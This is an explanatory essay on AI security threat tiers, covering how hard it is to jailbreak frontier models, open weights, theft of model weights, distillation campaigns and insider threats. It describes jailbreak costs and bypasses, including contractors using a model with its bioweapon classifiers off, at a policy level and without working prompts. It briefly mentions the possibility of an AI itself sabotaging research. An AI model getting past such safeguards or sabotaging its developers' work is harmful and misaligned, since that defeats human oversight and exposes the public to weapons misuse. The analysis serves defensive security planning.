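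AISI measures safeguards by the expert effort needed to defeat them. It compared two models released six months apart and found that the more resistant one took about 40 times as much effort to defeat for certain malicious requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours. The time depends heavily on the subject. Biological misuse took about five hours, while other harmful content took ten minutes. It also depends on the developer, and for the latest models Davies gave times of about 30 minutes for some companies and five hours for others.

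AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested. More capable models weren't reliably safer, since capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance that Davies reported. AISI usually attributes the differences to how much effort a company puts into its defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

Seven hours is short compared with the time needed to build a weapon. It fits within even the several days that RAND allows an OC1 attacker, so an amateur's main obstacle is skill. An amateur might need weeks to do what took an expert seven hours, or might never manage it. A longer attack also gives the developer more chances to notice suspicious requests and close the account.

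FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, instead measured resistance by estimating how much money it takes to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. To produce the estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it automatically combined known techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models.

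| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyberattacks; $58 for all subjects tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |

The two weaker models would be within an OC1 budget, while $14,000 is above the OC2 limit. But FAR.AI's estimates assume that the attacker already has its toolkit and puts in little effort. An expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. A high estimate also doesn't prove that a model is secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

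Developers' bug bounties provide another kind of evidence. An unclaimed bounty suggests that a jailbreak is hard to find, but the result also depends on the size of the prize and who takes part. An attacker who can sell a jailbreak for more than the prize has little reason to report it.

A refusal may also prompt a determined user to try another model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers could deter misuse better, since they can lead a user into a dead end. Such answers would work best against novices, who can't check them, and worst against experts. They would also mislead honest students whom a filter wrongly flagged.

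### One shared jailbreak

The skill needed to find a jailbreak protects a model only while the jailbreak stays private. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and publishes it, and 1,000 novices copy it before the developer blocks it, the expert's work comes to about 25 seconds per novice. The smartcard ratings have the same weakness.

A shared jailbreak gives a novice an expert's access to the model, but not an expert's ability to judge the answers or carry them out. It raises the chance of obtaining dangerous help but doesn't change the uplift from that help. How long the jailbreak works also matters, because a developer that finds it within hours can limit the harm, while an undetected jailbreak may remain available to every user for months.

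For this reason, a developer that worries about novices shouldn't test its safeguards only with novices. It needs to know whether anyone likely to share a jailbreak could find one, including hobbyists, criminals who sell access and researchers who publish carelessly. An intelligence service might be better at jailbreaking than any of them but would probably keep its methods secret. It may therefore pose less danger here than a slightly less skilled attacker who posts jailbreaks online.

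A useful policy would describe both the person who breaks the safeguards and the person who uses the model's help. For the known-weapons threshold, the first might be a skilled jailbreaker with several weeks to work, and the second a science student with no jailbreaking skill.

Attackers can also choose among models. If one company's model withstands weeks of effort and an equally useful model can be jailbroken for $58, an attacker will use the weaker one. FAR.AI found that some successful jailbreaks used components that a person could find in about 15 minutes on public forums and in code repositories. Better safeguards at one company still restrict access to abilities that only its model has, but they do less to limit help that is available elsewhere.

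### Sorting users by who they are

Vaccine researchers routinely ask many of the questions that would help a weapons maker, so filters strict enough to stop the weapons maker will also obstruct the researchers. Developers can ease this conflict by giving verified users more freedom than anonymous ones. Zhang describes such restrictions as one possible response when a model crosses a lower-priority threshold, and not releasing the model publicly as a stronger one. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public for cybersecurity reasons, while OpenAI planned to restrict only Astra's advanced security work.

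In another invented example, a model has 1,000 malicious novices among its ordinary users and two malicious specialists among its verified biologists. Each novice gains as much as in the first example, and each specialist gains as much as a trained team. If the developer removed the model's biology filters for everyone, the model would add about 0.96 expected successes. If the developer removed them only for verified biologists, and they worked perfectly for everyone else, the model would add 0.06.

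The remaining danger comes from people who are well equipped to use a model's help. Checking someone's passport and university post establishes who they are but not what they intend, so the radicalised microbiologist in Zhang's taxonomy might pass every check. A state could give its staff real research jobs, so verification would do little to keep them out.

Attackers can also take over a verified account. RAND's experts thought even amateurs could trick a technology company's staff into giving them access, and a university laboratory may be no better protected. A developer that gives verified users more dangerous help therefore needs to secure their logins and keep monitoring their requests. Verification makes this monitoring more useful, because a banned user can't simply open another account under a new name.

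### Publishing the weights opens the model to every tier

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a novice, a criminal gang and a state can all download the same file. There is then no point in ranking them by how hard they are to keep out, although they still differ in what they can do with the model.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer. They note that anyone who strips the safety features from a downloaded model can pass the altered copy on to many others, but that adapting and running the largest models takes expertise and a great deal of computing power. They therefore expect the danger from the most advanced open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

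That barrier protects against novices only if they have to run the model themselves. If a better-resourced group removes the safeguards and offers the altered model through a website, a novice needs only a browser. This can also happen with stolen weights, but open weights make the theft unnecessary. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times as easy to compromise as closed ones in AISI's testing, and Transformer's account of AISI's findings describes more limited progress in defending open-weight models.

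Open models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards remain useful. AISI found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays as small as it is now, an attacker blocked by a closed model could get similar help from a downloadable one within months. This comparison covers only cyberattacks, but there is older evidence from biology. Zhang reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons.

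Open release also benefits safety, because outside researchers can examine a model for flaws and defenders can run it on their own machines when they respond to an attack. Tse and colleagues don't rule out publishing powerful models, but they recommend stricter capability limits before release because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. An open developer should therefore test its model on the assumption that attackers in every tier will have a version without safeguards.

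### Why keep separate thresholds for novices and experts?

Some users are more dangerous than others, even though shared jailbreaks and open weights make it harder to keep a particular kind of user away from a model. A novice who gets step-by-step help with a known weapon adds to the number of people who can do what specialists already can. An expert who gets help with a new weapon may create a danger that didn't exist before. A model could provide one kind of help without the other, so a single threshold would be too loose for one group or too strict for the other.

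AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with software tools, may affect both groups at once. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that agents can operate specialised biological AI tools on a user's behalf, which makes the tools accessible to novices and lets experts generate and test many more designs. A model may cross both thresholds at about the same time, but developers would still need a different test for each.

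The novice threshold has already influenced releases. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. With only an expert threshold, the companies might have had less reason to add those safeguards.

If experts learn to use a model's new ability before novices do, an expert threshold can warn a developer earlier than waiting for untrained people to succeed in a laboratory. This is a good reason to test people with partial training as well, since they may be the first for whom a model supplies the one thing they lack. For example, testing a biology graduate who has never worked with viruses may be more informative than testing a philosophy student or a professor of virology.

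## Do the tiers fit theft of model weights?

RAND designed its scale for theft of model weights, and theft by outsiders is the danger it fits best. An outsider has to get into the network, reach the file and copy it out. The methods available at each step depend largely on the attacker's money, staff and time. Attackers in each tier can do everything that those in lower tiers can, so a network that keeps out a state's routine operations should also keep out a ransomware gang.

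### Matching controls to attacks

A developer can list the ways to reach the weights and choose a control for each. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sorts attacks into six categories: compromised staff devices, supply chains, physical attacks, cloud infrastructure, accounts that gain more access than they should have, and copying data out. It then describes ten controls. The table pairs some attacks from RAND's list with the most relevant of these controls.

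| Attack | RAND's scores, OC1 to OC5 | Most relevant control |
|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | Physical security keys that work only with the genuine login page |
| Exploiting flaws that already have a fix | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | Staff devices run only approved programs |
| Bribing an employee | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | A second employee has to approve access to the weights |
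| Reading signals that leak from hardware | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | None of the ten |
| Military takeover of a facility | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | None of the ten |

Several of the other controls are designed to limit an attacker who has already got past the first defence. Users of powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon expires. Even with a valid login, an attacker can't carry out sensitive operations from an unapproved network.

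The two gaps in the table are consistent with Anthropic's decision to leave targeted state attacks out of scope. Anthropic may still have defences against leaking signals, because it has described only a small part of its security programme. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the next edition, notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. So outsiders can see which attacks Anthropic has prepared for, but not how well each control works.

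### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. Faisal writes that the newspaper cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to requests for comment.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. But Anthropic had already conceded much of the substance in its August risk report, which stated that no leading developer, itself included, could yet defend against sophisticated insiders or against states using new chains of zero-days.

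Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that she thinks better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, which would slow development somewhat. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments with the companies.

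Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the government should require AI companies to do much more. OpenAI has publicly supported rules of this kind, urging governments in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* to make developers secure the systems they control. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI is also trying to counter state espionage and has reportedly hired from the CIA.

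Most coverage of the rating focused on China, although Anthropic's published scope already excluded a state that targets the company. The words "just below" SL3 are more informative, because SL3 is the level meant to stop crime syndicates and a company that falls short of it may not reliably stop them either.

A less alarming explanation is that RAND's SL3 also covers insiders with significant access, whereas Anthropic leaves out anyone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to the systems that process the weights. A company could defend itself well against gangs and still fall short of SL3 because it is not secure enough against insiders.

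Reviewers without internal access may overlook a secret defence and rate the company too low, or overlook a hidden flaw and rate it too high. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) reports that the rating applies to the companies rather than to their models, and a company may guard its newest model more closely than the rest. It is also unclear whether the reviewers checked RAND's list of measures or judged whether the companies could stop an OC3 operation.

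The danger can grow without a change in the rating. Two days before the newspaper's report, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened some encryption. American authorities did not consider the threat immediate or widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report. Still, a model that can find weaknesses in encryption is an unusually attractive target for an intelligence service, which might mount an OC5 operation instead of an OC4 one to steal it.

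### No confirmed theft by an outsider

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider broke in and stole the weights of a leading closed model. The known losses are still mainly leaks, such as those from Meta and Mistral that RAND cited in 2024.

Some serious failures have stopped short of theft. In 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw and obtained a key to its models. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider tipped off Anthropic in April. The company ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

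The contractors briefly had much of what a weight thief wants, a powerful model with some safeguards missing. But Anthropic could cut off their access, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights.

Small teams can also break into a leading AI company. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, got into OpenAI in September. Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) reports that what seems to be the same break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme. Attackers who get into a company's systems may still face further controls before they reach its weights.

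The lack of a confirmed theft is better evidence that criminals have not stolen model weights than that states have not. A gang that had stolen a famous model would probably try to sell it or demand a ransom, and either would attract attention, whereas an intelligence service would want to keep the theft secret.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a gang has stolen a certain model, and a 20 percent chance that a state has. The analyst also thinks a theft by a gang would have had a 30 percent chance of staying secret, and a theft by a state a 90 percent chance. After hearing of no theft, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 7 percent for the gang, but only to about 18 percent for the state. These figures are invented, but they show why an absence of reported thefts offers little reassurance about the attackers at the top of the scale.

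### A stolen copy can spread

RAND's tiers describe the people who steal model weights, but other people may use the weights to do harm. A state that stole the weights could pass a copy to an allied armed group. A state employee could also sell the file, or another hacker could steal it from the state.

States have lost dangerous digital tools before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA. Within weeks, one of them helped the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world, and the United States blamed North Korea for the attack. Once the tools were public, people could use them without the skill needed to make them.

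A model stolen by a state could still reach weaker groups, which weakens Google DeepMind's argument that a model that mainly helps less capable people does not need protection from the most capable thieves. In an invented example, a state has a 10 percent chance of stealing a model, and a stolen copy then has a 20 percent chance of reaching weaker groups. A gang has only a 3 percent chance of stealing it, but a 60 percent chance of selling or publishing it if it succeeds. The overall chance that the model is stolen and then spreads is 2 percent for the state and 1.8 percent for the gang.

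Weaker groups have a 2 percent chance of getting the model through the state route and a 1.8 percent chance through the gang route. A developer that stopped every gang but no states would therefore remove less than half of the danger from weaker groups, even though this was exactly the protection it seemed to need based on the direct thieves.

A state has good reasons to guard its copy, since a leak would end its exclusive advantage and might expose the theft. The model's age when it leaks also matters. If a stolen copy has a 2 percent chance of leaking each month, it has about an 11 percent chance of leaking within six months and a 38 percent chance within two years. But AISI found that the best open models recently matched the cyber abilities of leading closed ones after four to seven months, so many of the later leaks would give weaker groups little cyber ability that they couldn't already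 download.

Spread is therefore most worrying for an ability that open models are slow to acquire. To decide which thieves to stop, a developer needs to estimate both who might steal its model and how long the model will stay ahead of open ones.

### What the thief can do with the file

A thief also needs enough computing power to run the model. If the weights take up two terabytes and each AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, just holding the model takes 25 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, running one copy costs $75 an hour, or $54,000 for a 30-day month.

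An OC2 attacker who stole the weights by luck and had $10,000 left could run the model for less than six days. A crime syndicate with $1 million could run one copy for about a year and a half. A state with 100,000 such chips could run up to 4,000 copies at once. Compressing the model would lower the costs for all three, but the state would still get far more work out of it than the others.

So far this supports the ranking, since the groups best able to steal a model are also best able to use it. But how much a thief gains also depends on the models it already has, which can change the order. A government whose own developers are three months behind would advance by about three months. Another government with just as many chips but no strong developers might advance by several years. RAND's scale could place both governments' operations in the same tier, because it measures their ability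 to steal the weights.

A criminal gang usually has no models of its own, but it can download open ones. Stealing a model gives it whatever the model can do beyond the best open one, along with freedom from the developer's monitoring. That extra capability might be worth millions of dollars for finding zero-days, but it may be close to zero for writing phishing emails, in which case the gang would take a large risk for little gain.

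*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the company's concern that closing other routes to a model's abilities makes stealing the weights more attractive. Stricter checks on customers and defences against copying a model's answers make those abilities harder to get through an account, so a well-funded group has more reason to steal the weights. Anthropic also expects the weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security is less mature.

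### Copying abilities through ordinary accounts

In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers. The new model has different weights but may acquire some of the same abilities. The company doesn't need access to the original weights, so even perfect weight security would not prevent distillation.

In September 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling other companies' AI models on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Their targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

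The companies allegedly sent their requests through many routes. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used cloud providers, services that pass requests to several models, and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which got around American companies' regional restrictions. When a model's developer blocked one route, software switched automatically to another. The companies also checked the answers' quality, in case the model's developer had altered them as a defence.

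The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI development. The volume of traffic can't support that claim, because a count of tokens doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from them. Some of the dates also conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, and R1 itself came out in early 2025. These errors don't refute the general accusation, but they are a reason to treat the claims about particular models with caution.

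### Which tier is a distillation campaign?

RAND scored distillation at no more than 3 out of 5 for any tier, so it expected even a top-priority state operation to succeed only about half the time. If the agencies are right, ordinary companies have since repeatedly obtained useful results from distillation. Those results are not directly comparable with RAND's scores, because a distilled model can be useful without closely copying the original.

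The 2026 campaigns fall at a different point on the scale for each attribute. The cost in the table assumes five billion tokens at $15 per million.

| Attribute | Distillation campaign | Tier it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking skill | Little, since the companies used accounts and intermediaries | OC1 or OC2 |
| Cost of the answers | About $75,000 | OC3 |
| Time | Nearly two years | OC5 |
| Organisation behind it | AI developers able to train advanced models | OC4 or above |

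The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. That alone doesn't place the campaigns in RAND's top two tiers, which assume that an operation can draw on a state's resources. The government could have known about them without ordering them, paying for them or lending them its hackers.

Money and staff still matter, but mainly after the attacker has collected the answers. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in coding, cyberattacks or biology. At the same price, 10,000 transcripts of 20,000 tokens each would cost $3,000, which a lone OC2 attacker could afford. Turning the transcripts into a leading model takes the chips and engineers of a large developer. The scale measures how hard it is to gain access, which in this case takes little more than a subscription.

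The usual defences against theft do little to stop distillation. Five billion tokens of text take up about 20 gigabytes, or 1 percent of a two-terabyte file of weights, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay a weight thief for years could let a whole distillation campaign through. The agencies advise developers to look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance, and to share what they find with one another and with cloud providers. They also suggest subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers.

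Anthropic already alters some of what its models reveal by summarising their reasoning and using a smaller model to shorten the text they write between steps of a task. To measure the effect, Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic called the protection "not yet highly robust". The agencies report that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, the model that had these defences. The defences may still have worked, because they are meant to make the data less useful, not to prevent its collection.

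Distillation can also spread abilities further than a secret theft would, because several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. If distillation copies dangerous abilities, anyone can download a model that has them.

### Should one scale cover all of this?

Someone defending RAND could reply that its scale is meant only to judge whether a given operation could get the weights, so these cases don't count against it. On this view, who might receive a copy afterwards, what they could do with it and how much a rival could learn through an account are questions that need their own analysis, and the scale doesn't have to change to cover them.

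This is mostly right, and distillation is the clearest case for it. Adding a developer's customers to a ranking of attackers who break in to steal weights would make the ranking less useful, and armed guards at a data centre don't stop people from sharing subscriptions. A distillation campaign run through customer accounts needs its own description, which covers the number of accounts, the volume of answers and the attacker's ability to train a model.

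A developer still has to combine the separate analyses when deciding how much security to build around its model weights. If a rival has a 10 percent chance of stealing a model and, independently, a 50 percent chance of copying the important ability through distillation, it has a 55 percent chance of getting that ability. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 1 percent, the total falls only to 50.5 percent. That 4.5-point drop is half what it would be if distillation were impossible.

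Weight security keeps its full value for abilities that don't survive distillation. A developer could identify these abilities by extending Anthropic's test, training a model on its own product's answers and measuring what carries over. It would then know which abilities it can protect by securing the weights alone and which also need account-level protections.

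## Where do insiders belong?

An employee may have little money and no hacking skill but already has the access to a model's weights that an outsider would have to spend money, staff and time to get. RAND takes prior access into account, but its tiers rise mainly with an attacker's resources, so insiders are hard to place on the scale.

### Why RAND put insiders beside crime syndicates

RAND placed insiders in OC3, the tier for crime syndicates, because robust defence against either group takes a comparable investment. Its definition of the tier, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, gives a senior member of the research team as an example of an insider. According to a footnote, however, the measures against the two groups overlap only in part.

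The scale places insiders in OC3 based on what it costs to defend against them, but ranks other attackers by their own resources. A company can therefore use the placement to estimate roughly how much to spend on defending against insiders, but not to decide which defenses to buy.

The partial overlap is easy to see in individual defences:

| Defence | Effect on a crime syndicate | Effect on a dishonest employee |
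|---|---|---|
| Installing updates quickly | Closes known ways in | Little, since the employee can log in normally |
| Physical security keys | Make stolen passwords much less useful | Little, since the employee has a key |
| Approval by a second employee | Stops a gang that controls one account | Stops an employee acting alone |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow the copying of weights | Slow the copying of weights |
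| Staff screening and exit procedures | Little | May catch a dishonest applicant or cut off someone who is leaving |

A gang that has taken over an employee's account can do roughly what the employee can, so limits on what any one account can do work against both the gang and the employee. The other defences in the table mostly work against only one of them.

RAND's claim about comparable investment is harder to check because RAND published no separate costs for gangs and insiders. A single rating also can't show whether a company that falls short of SL3 is weak against gangs, insiders or both.

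The definition also describes gangs and insiders as separate attackers, although they can work together. A syndicate that pays an engineer has both a large budget and access, so it fits neither half of the definition. The company might require a second employee's approval to stop the engineer from acting alone, but the syndicate could trick that employee or steal their login.

### Know-how that fits in a conversation

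RAND returned to the problem in its July 2026 study of algorithmic insights, the design know-how behind AI models. These insights are valuable to a thief. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

The study lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of them carried over from RAND's work on weights. The six new ones are:

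- former employees
- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation
- hidden recorders or cameras inside a building
- watching or listening from outside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks what it knows

The experts counted former employees among the feasible routes even for OC1, the amateur tier. A former employee has no login and may have no budget, but can still remember how the company trained its best model, and the company can't revoke that knowledge. RAND's tiers don't account for this kind of access.

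Workshop participants consistently named human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people, as the most important threat. Only three of the study's 20 experts specialised in such attacks, so the finding isn't just a result of specialists promoting their own field. Part of the danger comes from honest staff who say too much at a conference or a dinner. It makes little sense to rank these staff as attackers, because they have no hostile intent. The attacker is the person questioning them, who may need only a conference ticket.

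This finding applies only partly to model weights. An employee can explain an important training technique in a short conversation but can't memorise a two-terabyte file. Limits on outgoing data can make it harder for an insider to steal the weights but do little to protect know-how, so an insider's rank has to depend on what the company is trying to protect.

The study also provides a test of the OC3 grouping. Its five security levels for insights match the five attacker tiers, and each level has a list of new measures against insiders:

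| Level | New insider and personnel measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 2 | 3 | Exit procedures, security training, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | 3 | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour |
| 4 | 7 | Reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays, limits on foreign travel |
| 5 | 4 | Government-style clearance, no remote work, living quarters on site |

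If OC3 covered all insiders, most of these measures should appear by level 3, but 11 of the 17 come later. The count is crude because it doesn't account for cost and leaves out measures listed elsewhere, such as dividing secrets into compartments so that few people know all of them. Still, the later measures make sense only if some insiders are much more dangerous than a disgruntled employee.

Those insiders are people whom a state has recruited or planted. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a planted researcher can reach only one area of work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that such a person would still be hard to detect, and describe level 5 clearances as a more direct but still imperfect defence. RAND therefore defends against insiders up to OC5, even though it defines them as part of OC3.

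### Three prosecutions

Court cases show how little an insider may need, and how hard it can be to tell whether anyone is behind them.

**Linwei Ding, Google.** Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded his own. He copied the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government and wrote that he planned to help China gain internationally competitive computing power.

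Law360 reports that the judge acquitted Ding of espionage, leaving only the theft conviction, which he is appealing. The US government still sanctioned his company and four entities linked to a Chinese investment firm in October 2026. Ding clearly hoped to benefit from Chinese policy, but that does not mean he worked for the Chinese government.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, and OpenAI fired him. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), investigators say cameras recorded him near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. A camera installed after the discovery recorded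 him checking behind the television. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments. Investigators also say that someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's spouse to ask how to build a continuous recorder. If the allegations are true, he used his access to the building and a thumb-sized device to get at information his job didn't entitle him to.

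Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He isn't charged with working for a government, but prosecutors say the Saudi government originally paid for one-way tickets for his wife and son, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. His lawyers reply that this man is a relative by marriage and that his wife left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report. Prosecutors also cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family when they argued against bail, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). A judge ordered him held in October, but he was out on bond by 25 November, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026).

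**Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter.** This older case doesn't involve AI, but its link to a state is much clearer. The Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes charges that he and a colleague, Ali Alzabarah, gave Saudi officials private information about Twitter users, including critics of the Saudi government. In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other offences. Saudi officials didn't have to break into Twitter's network because they had help from insiders.

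None of the three cases involved model weights. Prosecutors can only charge insiders who get caught, so the cases are better evidence of how insiders operate than of how many there are.

### Anthropic narrows its promise

In May 2025, Anthropic changed which insiders its ASL-3 security had to stop. Since October 2024, its policy had listed employees among the thieves this security had to stop. In a footnote, Anthropic promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

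Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May. Anthropic now promised to "mitigate basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for the first time.

The new footnote counts insiders as sophisticated if they have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, and as basic otherwise. "Sophisticated" normally describes skill, but here it describes access. A former state hacker working in sales would therefore rank as basic, below a careless engineer who can request access to those systems.

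Anthropic called the revision minor and explained it in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves many people getting a model without safeguards, which Anthropic considered more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It argued that the relatively few employees capable of stealing the weights did not significantly affect that risk. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

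Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, publicly accused the company of quietly weakening its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. He pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees could get access to systems that process weights, and thought it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could be well protected against criminal gangs without meeting the original requirements, because gangs often break in by taking over an employee's account.

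Greenblatt's last point is strong, because a gang that controls an engineer's account has much of the engineer's access. Anthropic could answer that some defences, such as security keys, stop the gang from taking over the account. But if those defences fail, the company depends on the same internal controls that would have to stop the engineer.

A single thief can publish the weights for everyone, which weakens Anthropic's argument about numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 employees can get access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing and publishing the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 18 percent, compared with about 2 percent if only 20 employees can get access. The risk therefore depends on how many employees can get access, a number Anthropic didn't publish.

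The comparison with jailbreaks is more persuasive, because a jailbreak is probably an easier way for many people to get dangerous help. But that reasoning applies just as well to theft by criminal gangs, which Anthropic kept in scope.

The revision changed the standard Anthropic had to meet before calling its security sufficient, but it doesn't show that Anthropic removed any protection. In October 2024 Anthropic had already described plans to end lasting high-privilege access to the weights, require another employee's approval for temporary access, plant fake weights as bait and have outside testers simulate insider attacks. Such controls also restrict the insiders whom the company later excluded. Still, changing the standard eight days before using it was bound to damage trust.

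### Separating access from outside backing

RAND puts insiders in one tier, and Anthropic divided them into two groups, mainly by access. Describing each insider's access and outside backing separately would be clearer. *Access* is what a person can reach or change without breaking in. *Outside backing* is the money, tools, training and protection that others provide.

RAND's tiers can still measure the backing. Outsiders stay where they are on the scale, in the row with no access, and insiders go in the rows below:

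| Access | Little or no backing (OC1 to OC2) | Criminal or commercial backing (OC3) | State backing (OC4 to OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lone hacker | Crime syndicate | Intelligence service |
| Ordinary staff access | Disgruntled salesperson | Support worker who sells a login | Employee planted by a state |
| Can reach the weights | Disgruntled engineer | Engineer paid by a rival company | Recruited researcher |
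| Can change the controls | Chief executive acting alone | Executive working for a criminal group | Executive under pressure from a state |

**A disgruntled employee** could belong in either of two rows, depending on their job. A salesperson would still have to find a way to get to the model weights, while an engineer may need only a plausible reason to access them. Limiting outgoing data, requiring a colleague's approval and quickly removing access when someone leaves should stop most people who act alone and on impulse.

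A recruited researcher may have the same access as the disgruntled engineer, but an intelligence service can show the researcher how to avoid setting off alarms, supply tools and offer a safe place to go afterwards. It might also recruit the colleague who has to approve the researcher's requests. The company therefore needs compartments that limit what any small group can take, along with the personnel measures RAND introduces at levels 4 and 5.

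**A chief executive** may have no login to the model weights, but can replace the head of security, approve an exception or order someone else to make a copy. Logs help only if the people who read them don't depend on the chief executive for their jobs. Outside backing matters less here, because someone who can change the controls needs less help to get around them.

The two axes don't produce a single ranking. The table doesn't show whether a planted salesperson is more dangerous than a chief executive acting alone, so a regulator that wants one number would still have to decide which ranks higher. But 12 boxes are few enough that a company can at least consider each one.

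A more serious difficulty is that it's usually hard to see whether an insider has backing. Prosecutors and defence lawyers disagree about what Alfozan's contacts mean, and after a full trial a judge overruled the jury on Ding's links to the Chinese government. An employer has far less evidence than a court, but it can check an insider's access in its own records.

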